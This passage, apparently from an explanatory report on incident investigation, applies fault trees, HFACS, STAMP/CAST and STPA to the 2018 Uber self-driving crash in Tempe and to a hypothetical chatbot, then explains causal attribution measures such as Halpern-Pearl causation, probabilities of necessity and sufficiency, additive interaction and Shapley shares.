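Both chains are accurate but incomplete. Someone who writes down only one answer at each step has to choose between them at the first question, and the choice often depends on which evidence is easiest to get. Anyone who watched the cabin video could see that the operator was looking down, while the software's labels became public only because Uber gave investigators its data.

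Critics of event chains object that people tend to stop at a convenient culprit. The NTSB found that the "probable cause" was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its lack of measures against inattention, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Green notes in *Death By Uber 1* that prosecutors charged the operator while Uber escaped all liability. Someone who read only the first line of the finding might conclude that a better operator would have solved the problem.

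Uber had already tried that remedy. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, but the hazard remained. Defenders of the method can reply that a good investigator keeps asking why after reaching an individual, and follows more than one branch. The NTSB did both. It addressed two of its six recommendations to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber, and none to the operator. Three of them treated inattentive operators as a risk that companies should plan for. But the method depends heavily on the person using it, because nothing in the five questions requires anyone to look for a second branch.

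### Layers of safeguards

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model discourages investigators from blaming a single culprit. In the model, an organisation has several safeguards, one behind another, and each has gaps, like the holes in slices of cheese. Harm occurs when the gaps line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which are mistakes and violations by the people closest to the event, from latent failures, which may go unnoticed in a design or policy for years.

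| Safeguard | Gap on the night | When the gap opened |
|---|---|---|
| Path prediction by Uber's software | Earlier positions lost, no allowance for crossing mid-block | During design |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | One-second hold, then only a gentle slowdown | During design |
| Volvo's warning and braking | Off while Uber's software was driving | When Uber modified the car |
| Operator | Eyes on the phone | Repeatedly during the trip |
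| Second operator | Not in the car | Autumn 2017 |
| Supervisors' review of cabin video | Rarely done | Months before |
| State approval of testing | No review of safety plans | 2015 |

Six of these seven gaps existed before the car left the garage. An investigator who starts with the last six seconds could easily miss that Uber had removed the second operator, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events. Uber cut the position after a new tablet made recording easier, and this let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB argues that the second operator had also helped watch the road, and that their presence had reminded the first operator to keep watching.

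Calling something a gap implies that closing it would have helped, and the evidence for this varies by layer. The evidence is strongest for Volvo's own automatic braking. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and the braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the system's pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, roughly the speed of the car that night. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a motorised dummy and a bicycle, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The evidence is much weaker for state approval, because nobody can say whether a reviewer in Arizona would have noticed the hold on braking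 or the unwatched cabin video.

Several of the gaps in Tempe were connected, though the picture also suggests that gaps line up by bad luck. Uber's engineers accepted a delay in braking because they expected the operator to step in, and the operator probably relaxed because the software usually drove well. Reason's model allows for such connections, but someone filling in a table like the one above can overlook them. They matter a great deal to any calculation of how likely the harm was.

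### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s for this kind of calculation. The analyst writes the harm at the top and works down to the events that could cause it, joining them with two main kinds of gate. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

A simple tree for a crash like Tempe has "the car hits a pedestrian at speed" at the top. Below it is an AND gate with four branches:

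- A pedestrian is in the car's path.
- Uber's software fails to brake in time. This happens if its sensors miss the pedestrian, or if it recognises the danger late and its rules then prevent hard braking.
- Volvo's system fails to brake in time, because it is off or because it misses the pedestrian.
- The operator fails to brake in time, because of looking away or reacting too slowly.

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to produce the harm. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave too few to produce the harm. The last three branches can each fail in two ways, so this tree has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal cut sets. The one that occurred in Tempe contains five events: a pedestrian in the path, late recognition, restricted braking, Volvo's system off and the operator looking away. The other seven describe crashes that could have happened but didn't. Including these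 other crashes is the tree's main advantage over an event chain, since an engineer can look for the shortest cut sets and add protection there first.

Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods to the Tempe crash for a British road safety project. His fault tree has no OR gates because he was describing an event that had already happened, so it has only one cut set and covers no other route to a crash. He places four conditions under an AND gate to explain why Herzberg crossed where she did: drugs, a brick path that looked like a crossing, small unlit signs and a direct line to a homeless shelter. Read literally, this means she would not have crossed there if any one of the four had been absent. Nobody knows that, and a sober person might well have taken the same short cut.

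Relying on preliminary facts affected Stanton's tree even more. He describes an unlit road, but the NTSB found that five of the six nearby street lights were working. His tree includes the disabled Volvo system as the only braking failure and omits the hold in Uber's own software, so anyone who used the tree to plan repairs would have left that delay in place. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) connects such trees to a formal theory of what counts as a cause, one of the tests discussed in the next section, but no test can find an event that the analyst left out of the tree.

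#### Multiplying probabilities

If the events in a cut set are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of their separate probabilities. Adding the results for all the cut sets gives approximately the probability of the harm, as long as the numbers are small. Suppose a system has three safeguards and each fails once in 100 uses. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability

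0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that disables all three. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Each safeguard's remaining failures, which have a probability of 0.0095, are still independent.

0.0005 + 0.0095³ ≈ 0.000501, or about 5 in 10,000.

The true risk is about 500 times higher than the first estimate. Each safeguard still fails once in 100 uses, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Even if only one failure in a thousand were shared, the risk would be about 11 in a million, or 11 times the first estimate.

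The calculation also changes which repairs are worth making. Halving the shared failures cuts the total risk roughly in half, while halving every safeguard's independent failures cuts it by less than 1%. Adding a fourth safeguard that the same common cause would disable also cuts it by less than 1%. Similarly, a second filter on a chatbot adds little protection if it misses the same disguised requests as the first, which is likely if both were trained on similar data.

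In Tempe, turning on Uber's software was a common cause because it automatically turned off Volvo's warning and braking and probably also made the operator less attentive, an effect called automation complacency. Research in aviation and other fields has found that people are poor at monitoring automated systems and detect failures less well when failures are rare. A human operator can therefore become a less reliable safeguard as the car fails less often.

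Analysts can include a known common cause by giving it its own box in the tree, and they can allow for unknown ones by assuming that some share of failures happen together, as in the calculation above. Industries with long records can estimate that share from past failures, but a developer without such a record has to guess. The separate probabilities can be badly wrong too. On the night of the crash, the trained operator was looking away about a third of the time, when someone might have assumed one time in 100. Uber could have measured the rate beforehand from cabin video it already had.

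### HFACS

Fault trees are well suited to equipment that either works or fails, but much of what went wrong at Uber was a matter of supervision and management. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) builds on Reason's model and gives investigators a fixed list of categories to check. Shappell and Wiegmann developed it for aviation around 2000. An investigator begins with the acts closest to the accident and works upwards through four levels. With the facts from the NTSB's final report, the Tempe crash looks like this:

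| Level | Findings in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The operator watched a programme on her phone, against company rules, and reacted too late. |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | She was alone in the car with a repetitive task, and the automation usually worked. |
| Unsafe supervision | Supervisors rarely reviewed cabin video, although they knew that other operators had used phones. |
| Organisational influences | Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had that duty but no background in safety management. |

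The main benefit of HFACS comes from its upper two levels. An investigator who has to fill in "unsafe supervision" will ask who was checking the operators, even if the phone use seems to explain everything. HFACS also separates exceptional violations, which are out of character, from routine ones, which have become a habit that the organisation tolerates. Stanton classifies the phone use as routine. The 18 earlier cases support this, and Uber may have missed many others because it usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible violation.

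But HFACS has no natural place for the software that was driving the car, because it treats people as the ones who commit unsafe acts and machines as part of their surroundings. Stanton puts both the misclassification of Herzberg and the disabled Volvo system under "technological environment", one of the preconditions for human error. That is an odd category for software that was steering, accelerating and deciding whether to brake. Ezell and colleagues partly solve the problem by treating the AI agent's own errors as the ones to explain, but their approach leaves out the two upper levels of HFACS, which are the most useful here.

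The original scheme also covers only causes within the company, so it leaves out Arizona's decision not to review safety plans. Stanton mentions that some later versions add a level for government. Fixed categories can also mislead because an investigator may feel obliged to find something for each one. The NTSB, which did not use HFACS, noted that Uber seldom carried out the drug tests its own policy required and took this as a sign of a poor safety culture. That may fairly describe the company, but the NTSB also found that operator impairment played no part in the crash, so the missing tests did not contribute to it.

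### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist and safety engineer at MIT, proposed a more radical change in 2004. In her model, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a matter of control. A controller is any person, organisation or program that directs something else. It acts on a picture of the situation that it updates with feedback. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits. This can happen even if every component works as its designers intended, just as Uber's software followed its rules correctly throughout the last 1.2 seconds before the crash.

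CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the five-step procedure for applying this model to a past accident.

Investigators first define the loss and the limit that should have prevented it. Here, the loss was Herzberg's death. A suitable limit would be that whenever a person is in the car's path, something must brake the car in time. This wording leaves open whether the operator, Uber's software or Volvo's system should have braked.

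**2. The analyst maps the control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the instructions that pass down and the feedback that should come back up. In this case, the software controlled the car, and the operator supervised the software. Engineers set the software's rules. Managers decided how many operators to use and how to oversee them. Arizona and the federal government could set conditions for testing.

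**3. Investigators ask why each controller's action made sense at the time.** People rarely set out to cause an accident, so an action that looks foolish afterwards usually had a reason.

| Controller | What it did or failed to do | Why this could have seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Stopped watching the road | She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand and had recently won an award for her performance. |
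| Engineers | Delayed hard braking and disabled Volvo's system | False alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres, two braking systems might conflict, and an operator was there to take over. |
| Managers | Removed the second operator | The tablet had simplified that person's main task, and Uber could run more cars with the same staff. |
| Arizona | Allowed testing without reviewing safety plans | Its rules relied on a person being able to take control, and Stanton suggests that it hoped for investment. |

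The software is also a controller, but it had no reasons for its actions, so the analyst asks why its internal representation of the situation was wrong, and then why its engineers thought the design was acceptable.

**4. Investigators look for weaknesses in the whole structure.** The engineers relied on the operator, the operator relied on the software, and the managers removed a person because the job seemed easier. Each decision looked safer than it was because someone or something else appeared to be covering the risk. They lacked feedback that could have corrected this. Supervisors seldom watched the cabin video, and the software didn't show the operator that it was holding back the brakes.

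Uber's accident record may have been falsely reassuring as well. Since September 2016, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle had hit Uber's car in 33 of them, and 25 of those were rear-end collisions. Managers who saw these figures could easily have concluded that other drivers were the main danger. The record may even have made unnecessary braking look like the greater risk, though the NTSB doesn't say so.

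**5. Recommend changes to the structure.** After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking active, removed the one-second hold, put a second person back in the car, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. It also changed the frequency of its own radars to solve the radar problem, and worked with Volvo on a rule for choosing between braking commands. These changes show that the conflict between the two systems was real, but that Uber could have fixed it before testing on public roads.

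Stanton's own CAST analysis, written eight months before the NTSB finished, differs on step 4 because he found mainly failures of control rather than feedback. That is hard to accept given the NTSB's evidence about unwatched video and missing alerts. The disagreement probably reflects the facts available to him more than a flaw in the method, but it shows that two competent people can produce different CAST analyses of the same crash.

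### Objections to the systemic methods

Leveson's approach takes more effort than the others. Stanton and two other human factors specialists rated the methods he had tried. Their ratings are expert judgements, not measurements.

| | Fault tree | HFACS | STAMP and CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | medium | high | low |
| Time needed | medium | medium | high |
| Evidence of reliability | high | medium | no rating |
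| Covers all levels, from equipment to government | no | no | yes |

Overall, the raters preferred another systemic method, AcciMap, which they judged quicker and easier to use than CAST. Introduced by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen in 1997, AcciMap is a chart of decisions and events at every level from equipment to government, linked by arrows. It has no built-in list of categories, so its results depend on the analyst's judgement and are hard to combine across cases.

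A company with thousands of minor failures a week could not give each one a full CAST analysis. The effort is easier to justify for a death or a near miss of similar severity. The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash took 20 months anyway, and most of the work in such an investigation is collecting evidence that any method would need.

Engineers also object that CAST gives no probabilities. It can show that nobody was checking the operators, but not whether fixing this would prevent more deaths than fixing the path prediction. Supporters of systemic methods reply that the numbers in a fault tree are often guesses, and that a precise figure based on wrongly assuming that failures are independent is worse than none. The common-cause calculation supports them on this point. But a company with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first. A sensible compromise is to use CAST to find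 the connections between safeguards, then include those connections in a fault tree wherever there are data to support a number.

Hindsight is harder to deal with, because an investigator who knows that someone died will find weaknesses at every level of almost any organisation, and a method that covers every level gives them more places to look. The NTSB's vice chairman wrote in a statement attached to the report that the sequence of events had been "predictable except for the exact time and place", which is easy to say afterwards. To try to counter this bias, investigators ask why each action made sense at the time, but they still choose whose actions to ask about.

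The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence from before the accident. Uber's training course taught operators to watch for jaywalkers and used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians. Operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber therefore knew about this risk and prepared its staff for it, so criticising its software for making no allowance for jaywalkers doesn't rely on hindsight. There is no similar evidence that anyone at Uber foresaw how the changing labels and the hold on braking would combine.

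### Use on AI systems since 2024

These methods have begun to reach AI more broadly, partly because regulators are asking for causal analysis. Ezell and colleagues note that the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, called on companies to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes. The EU had not explained how to do this or what information to use.

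*Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) was an early attempt to make such analysis less laborious. Simon Mylius, a systems engineer, used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, so that researchers could collect information about causes from many cases. It was a four-week course project, and Mylius warned users to keep the approach's shortcomings in mind. Models have improved greatly since then and could probably draw a respectable fault tree from a good report. The information in the report is a more serious limit. The first news stories about Tempe described a dark road and a crash that police thought unavoidable. From those stories alone, a model could have guessed that the software had misclassified Herzberg, but hardly that engineers had programmed the software to wait a second before braking.

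STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), the counterpart of CAST, uses Leveson's ideas to look for hazards before anyone is hurt. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps the control structure, and asks when each control action would be unsafe. This can happen in four ways: the controller fails to act when it should, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long. Finally, the analyst works out what could lead to each unsafe action.

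For the cleaning-products chatbot from the first section, STPA would probably have revealed the fatal combination of failures early. The analyst would examine two control actions: the program passing a customer's question to the model, and the filter blocking a dangerous draft. Asking when the first would be unsafe leads quickly to the case where no safety sheet has arrived. Asking when the filter might fail to act leads to the same missing sheet. The analyst can find this common cause without running any test conversations, but the analysis doesn't measure how often lookups fail.

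Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. He observed that the leading companies had all published safety frameworks but did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. He found that STPA could identify causal factors that a less structured analysis might miss. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that any of those factors has caused harm. Researchers would need to compare the additional factors with later incidents to learn whether they were the important ones. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that shares its title with Leveson's best-known book, extends the approach to the possibility that people lose control of AI systems altogether, and argues that a disaster never has a single root cause.

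Investigating an incident with a language model is in one way harder than investigating the Tempe crash. Uber's software recorded a label and a predicted path for Herzberg several times a second, so investigators could see exactly how it misinterpreted the scene. A language model's internal calculations contain no such labels, and its written reasoning may not match them. Investigators can still reconstruct much of the control structure around the model, including what input it received, which safeguards were active and who approved the design, but they need organisational records as well as technical ones. Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging what users and AI agents did, and keeping records of design changes after release, assumptions about risk and how decisions were approved. Without the design and approval records, an investigator in Tempe could have established that the car waited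 a second before it tried to slow down, but not why Uber had designed it to wait.

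## How can the contribution of each factor be measured when factors interact?

Investigators of a serious harm usually find several contributing factors. If each factor caused separate harms, a company could decide which to fix first by counting the harms each one caused. When factors interact, the number of harms prevented by removing one depends on which others remain, so a factor's contribution can't be measured until someone specifies which situations to compare.

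### Structural causal models

Structural causal models make such comparisons precise. They consist of variables and, for each variable, a rule that calculates its value from its direct causes. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Joseph Halpern (2014) compares the rules to assignment statements in a program, because each works in only one direction. For example, rain makes the pavement wet, but wetting the pavement with a hose doesn't make it rain.

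The cleaning-products chatbot from the first section needs five variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Variable | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| L | The lookup fails | Comes from outside the model |
| Q | The customer asks about mixing products | Comes from outside the model |
| D | The chatbot drafts a dangerous answer | 1 if L = 1 and Q = 1 |
| F | The filter has nothing to check the draft against | Same as L |
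| H | The customer comes to harm | 1 if D = 1 and F = 1 |

In a graph of the model, an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects:

```
Q → D → H
L → D
L → F → H
```

The two arrows leaving L show that the failed lookup is a common cause.

To work out what a change would do, an analyst makes an intervention, which means fixing one variable at a chosen value instead of letting its usual rule set it, and leaving every other rule alone. Giving the filter its own copy of the safety sheets would fix F at 0. The chatbot would still draft the dangerous answer, but the filter would block it. Fixing L at 0 would prevent the dangerous draft as well.

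An intervention can have a different result from what past records suggest. In the company's logs, dangerous drafts are far more common when the filter has nothing to check, because a failed lookup causes both. But if an engineer deliberately left the filter with nothing to check, the drafts would stay the same, since no arrow runs from F to D.

Real chatbots are less predictable than these rules. Halpern suggests keeping the rules exact and putting the remaining variation into extra variables from outside the model, such as the wording of the question. The analyst can then assign probabilities to those variables.

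### When the "but for" test fails

Under the usual legal test of causation, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the model above, L and Q both pass, because changing either from 1 to 0 changes H to 0.

Now suppose the company installs two filters and, to limit false alarms, blocks a draft only when both flag it. One night both filters are off and a dangerous answer reaches a customer. Turning on either filter alone would not have blocked the answer, because the other still could not have flagged it. Neither disabled filter therefore passes the test, although the harm would not have happened if both had been working.

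Halpern and Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal modelling, proposed a solution in 2001. Their account of "actual causation", the causes of one particular event, applies the but-for test while holding some of the other variables at chosen values. If the second filter had been on, switching off the first would have determined whether the harm occurred. The same is true in reverse, so both disabled filters count as causes.

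This freedom to imagine other values allowed too much, and critics found cases where irrelevant events counted as causes. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) restricted it further by letting the analyst hold variables only at the values they actually had. The second filter was off, so the analyst may not imagine it on. Under the modified definition, the two disabled filters together are the cause, and each is only "part of a cause".

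The distinction has a practical use, which shows up in a comparison with a company that blocks a draft when either filter objects.

| Blocking rule, with both filters off | But-for test | 2001 and 2005 definitions | 2015 definition | Repair that would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | Each passes | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Either filter |
| Both filters must object | Each fails | Each is a cause | Each is part of a cause | Both filters |

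The but-for test also fails when a backup cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose the customer follows the chatbot's bad advice but would otherwise have opened a forum post with the same advice. In Halpern's version, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and the second rock would have broken it if the first had missed. The modified definition handles both cases by holding fixed what actually happened. The customer never opened the forum post, and with that fact held fixed, removing the chatbot's answer removes the harm. The answer was therefore a cause, and the post wasn't.

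This works only if the model has a variable for whether the customer opened the post. Without one, the chatbot and the forum are represented exactly like the two filters, and each becomes part of a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* that a suitable choice of variables can accommodate differing judgements about what caused an event. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model describes the world better. That is reasonable among researchers, but in a lawsuit each side could choose the variables that suit it, so a causal verdict is of little use unless the model is given with it.

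*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) offers another definition, which starts from sets of conditions that are together enough for the outcome. On Halpern and Pearl's examples, it disagrees with the modified definition only once, in a case where Halpern accepts that the modified definition gives the wrong answer. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes several later refinements, including an extension to systems that involve real chance. For most incidents, the choice of variables probably matters more than the choice of definition.

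All these definitions give yes-or-no answers. Hana Chockler and Halpern added a "degree of responsibility", equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. Suppose two filters are both disabled. If both must flag an output to block it, each disabled filter scores 1/2, because the other would also have to be turned on. If one flag is enough, each scores 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1, and they ignore how likely the changes were, so a fault that occurs every hour can score the same as one that occurs once in a decade.

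### The probabilities of necessary and sufficient causation

When investigators can't establish what would have happened in one case, they may still be able to estimate its probability. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study two such probabilities:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the factor, given that the factor and the harm both occurred.
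- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the factor would have produced the harm, given that neither occurred.

Let p1 be the rate of harm when the factor is present and p0 the rate when it is absent. Under two assumptions explained below,

PN = 1 − p0/p1

PS = (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0)

Suppose a chatbot's filter sometimes times out. Harm occurs in 10 of every million conversations where the filter times out, and in 1 of every million where it works. Of the 10 harms, 1 would have happened anyway, so the timeout was necessary for the other 9, and the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.9. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is calculated from the conversations that ended safely with a working filter, which are 999,999 of every million. A timeout would have led to harm in 9 of them, so PS is about 9 in a million.

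The timeout was therefore very probably necessary for any given harm that followed one, even though timeouts almost never lead to harm. This pattern is typical of rare harms. An engineer can be right that the filter times out constantly and nothing happens, and a lawyer can also be right that the customer would probably be unhurt if the filter had worked.

*Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (Hannart and Naveau, 2017) takes p1 and p0 from climate models run with and without human influence, and suggests that PN is more relevant to judges and PS to planners. For rare harms, relying on PS could mislead a planner, because a PS of 9 in a million looks negligible. Multiplying p1 − p0 by the number of conversations exposed to the factor gives a better guide. If the filter times out in 10 million conversations a day, fixing the timeouts would prevent about 90 harms a day.

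PS also depends heavily on how the analyst defines the event. Suppose the event is a dangerous answer to a question about mixing products, instead of an injury, and that 30% of such questions get a dangerous answer when the filter times out and 1% do when it doesn't. PS is then about 0.29 and PN about 0.97. This broader event can occur without everything else that has to go wrong before someone is hurt.

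#### Two assumptions

The formulas require no confounding, meaning that conversations with and without the timeout must be alike in everything else that affects the risk. Then p0 equals the rate the affected conversations would have had if the filter had worked.

They also require that the factor never prevents a harm. This assumption can fail. For example, a filter might block a correct warning along with the bad answers, so a timeout would occasionally prevent a harm. Tian and Pearl show that 1 − p0/p1 is then only a lower bound on PN. In the timeout example, PN could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1. It would be 1 if the timeouts prevented every harm that would otherwise have occurred and caused all 10 observed harms. PS would then rise only from 9 to 10 in a million. The second assumption therefore matters much less than the first for rare harms with a large difference between p1 and p0.

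Courts have used a rule of thumb based on the same reasoning. If exposure to something more than doubles the risk of a disease, PN is above 0.5, so someone who was exposed and got the disease would "more probably than not" have avoided it without the exposure. Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative when there is no confounding, because the true PN can be higher than the formula gives.

#### What chance means

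The formulas assume that outcomes look random only because some facts, such as a customer's exact wording, were not recorded. Those facts stay the same when the analyst considers what would have happened without the timeout. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) considers systems in which some randomness would remain even if every fact were known, so the outcome without the timeout is drawn again at random. If the model includes everything else that affects the outcome, PN becomes 1 − p0 and PS becomes p1. With the same two rates, PN rises from 0.9 to 0.999999, because a conversation that ended badly with the timeout would have only a one-in-a-million chance of ending badly without it.

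Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, which is some reason to use the fresh draw. But the customer's question and willingness to follow bad advice would have been the same if the filter had worked, and these probably explain much of why only some conversations lead to harm. Unless someone has shown otherwise, 0.9 is the safer figure.

### Additive interaction

PN and PS describe one factor at a time. To study two factors, an analyst needs the rate of harm with both present, with each present alone, and with neither. In a variant of the cleaning-products case, the chatbot sometimes answers safely without a safety sheet, and most customers ignore bad advice. Factor A is a missing safety sheet, and factor B is a question about mixing products. The figures are invented and give harms per million uses.

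| | Other question | Question about mixing (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety sheet present | 1 | 3 |
| Safety sheet missing (A) | 2 | 40 |

Alone, A adds 1 harm to the background of 1, and B adds 2. If their effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. It is actually 40, so the interaction is responsible for the other 36:

40 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 36

The formula adds 1 because the 2 and the 3 each include the background, so subtracting both removes it twice. A result of zero would mean no additive interaction, and the result can also be negative.

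One could also compare the factors by multiplying. A doubles the background rate and B triples it, which would give 6 with both. Here 40 is well above 6 as well as 4, so both comparisons point the same way. They don't always. Course slides from UCSF (2017), the University of California, San Francisco, give risks of lung cancer that amount to the following cases per 10,000 people:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
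|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 11 | 67 |
| Smokers | 95 | 450 |

Smokers exposed to asbestos had 450 cases per 10,000, far more than the 151 predicted by adding the separate effects but fewer than the roughly 579 predicted by multiplying them. Removing asbestos would prevent 355 cases per 10,000 smokers and only 56 per 10,000 non-smokers, even though exposure multiplies the risk by less than 5 for smokers and by about 6 for non-smokers. Comparing only these multipliers could wrongly suggest that protecting non-smokers is more urgent.

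This is why the additive scale is usually better for deciding what to fix. Pearce and Greenland (2022) recount the argument in epidemiology that interaction should mean a departure from additivity when the consequences of a decision depend on the number of cases it causes or prevents. According to the reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, neither scale reveals a mechanism. An engineer who finds an interaction of 36 knows that the two factors are much worse together, but still has to find out where in the software they interact.

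When researchers know only how many times higher each rate is than the background, they can put those ratios into the same formula to get the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI). *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* explains that multiplying the RERI by the background risk gives the absolute risk due to interaction. In the chatbot example the background risk is 1 per million, so an interaction of 36 per million gives a RERI of 36. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* describes a related measure, the attributable proportion, which divides the interaction by the combined risk. Here that is 36/40, so about 90% of the harms that occur with both factors present are due to their interaction.

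### Why shares of blame can exceed 100%

When both factors are present, providing the safety sheet cuts the rate from 40 to 3, which prevents 92.5% of the harms. Stopping questions about mixing cuts it from 40 to 2, which prevents 95%. Both percentages are correct, although they add up to 187.5%. Each is also the PN of the factor removed when the other factor is present.

If neither factor ever prevents a harm, the 40 harms divide roughly into 1 that would happen anyway, 1 that needs only A, 2 that need only B, and 36 that need both. Those 36 count towards both percentages because fixing either factor would prevent them. Fixing A therefore removes most of the benefit of fixing B.

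The total of the shares can also be far too low. Suppose the two filters that must both flag an output to block it allow 1 harm per million when both work and 40 per million when at least one is off. If both are off, repairing only one prevents nothing, so each filter's share is 0% and the total is 0%, even though repairing both would prevent 97.5% of the harm. Engineers who repaired one filter and saw no improvement could wrongly conclude that the filters didn't matter.

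Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they estimate what fraction of a disease would disappear without a given exposure. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that these fractions can sum to more than 100%. Adding them can give a wrong total even when the factors don't interact, because of how each fraction is calculated. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, no one has both of the two exposures. Their fractions sum to 54%, but removing both exposures would prevent only about 44% of cases. The formula for each exposure treats everyone without it as having only the background risk, so it ignores the cases due to the other exposure.

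The percentage of harms that removing a factor would prevent can also understate that factor's role. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a distinction between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the factor, and etiologic cases, in which the factor played a causal part. The customer who would otherwise have followed the forum post is an etiologic case but not an excess case, because the chatbot's answer caused the injury even though removing the chatbot would not have prevented it.

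### The Shapley division

Sometimes people need shares that add up to the total, for example to split the cost of compensation between two suppliers. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives such shares by removing the factors one at a time in every possible order and averaging each factor's effect across those orders.

In the chatbot example, the factors together add 39 harms per million to the background of 1.

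| Order of removal | Harms prevented by removing A | Harms prevented by removing B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 40 − 3 = 37 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| B, then A | 2 − 1 = 1 | 40 − 2 = 38 |
| Average | 19 | 20 |

With two factors, each factor's share is its separate effect plus half of the interaction, which is 1 + 18 = 19 for A and 2 + 18 = 20 for B. The shares add up to 39.

Cox (1985), in *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications*, used game theory to derive a way of dividing risk among interacting causes and proved that it was the only one that satisfies three reasonable principles. Under Shapley's method, the shares always add up to the total, a factor that never changes the risk gets nothing, and two interchangeable factors get the same amount.

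But A's share of 19 does not predict how many harms fixing A would prevent, which is 37 per million if B remains and 1 if B has already been fixed. The shares also don't mean that A caused 19 particular harms and B caused 20 others, because 36 of the 39 harms needed both. Splitting those 36 evenly follows a rule of fairness, and no experiment could show that a different split, such as 30 to 6, was the right one.

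The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the factors. A safety sheet is missing from the chatbot's input only if the lookup fails and the program continues anyway. If the analyst counts these as two factors, each gets 12.5, so the missing sheet's combined share rises from 19 to 25 and B's share falls from 20 to 14. A supplier responsible for B would therefore have a good reason to ask for the longer list, even though every rate of harm is the same.

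Longer lists also take more computation, because ten factors can be removed in 3,628,800 orders. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) averaged over randomly chosen orders for ten stroke risk factors, and they recommend using at least 1,000 orders. They also drew a causal graph, because removing one factor can change another. A better diet, for example, affects stroke risk both directly and by lowering blood pressure. Preventing a failed lookup would likewise restore the filter, and a calculation that ignored this would understate the lookup's contribution if the lookup failure were removed first. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that such errors may affect averages less than results for a single order, because the errors partly cancel.

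### Why the estimates are uncertain

The worked examples assume that the rates are known. For real AI harms they usually aren't.

Confounding is a serious problem because the conditions that break safeguards, such as a product recall, often bring dangerous uses too. Suppose the filter times out in 10% of conversations, mostly after recalls, and the observed rates are still 10 per million with a timeout and 1 per million without. Suppose also that the rate in the affected conversations would have been 5 per million if the filter had worked. PN is then (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5, not 0.9. Tian and Pearl give a correction for this, but it requires knowing what the overall rate would be if the filter always worked. An experiment that switched off the filter at random could measure that rate, though it would be hard to justify on real customers.

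Adjusting for recalls would help if the company recorded them, but the company can't adjust for factors nobody measured, such as a customer's health or trust in the chatbot. Researchers then have to settle for a range of possible values. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to narrow that range when only part of the causal graph is known. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) uses stronger assumptions to develop efficient estimates of PN and PS, but includes the caveat that those assumptions may not hold in practice.

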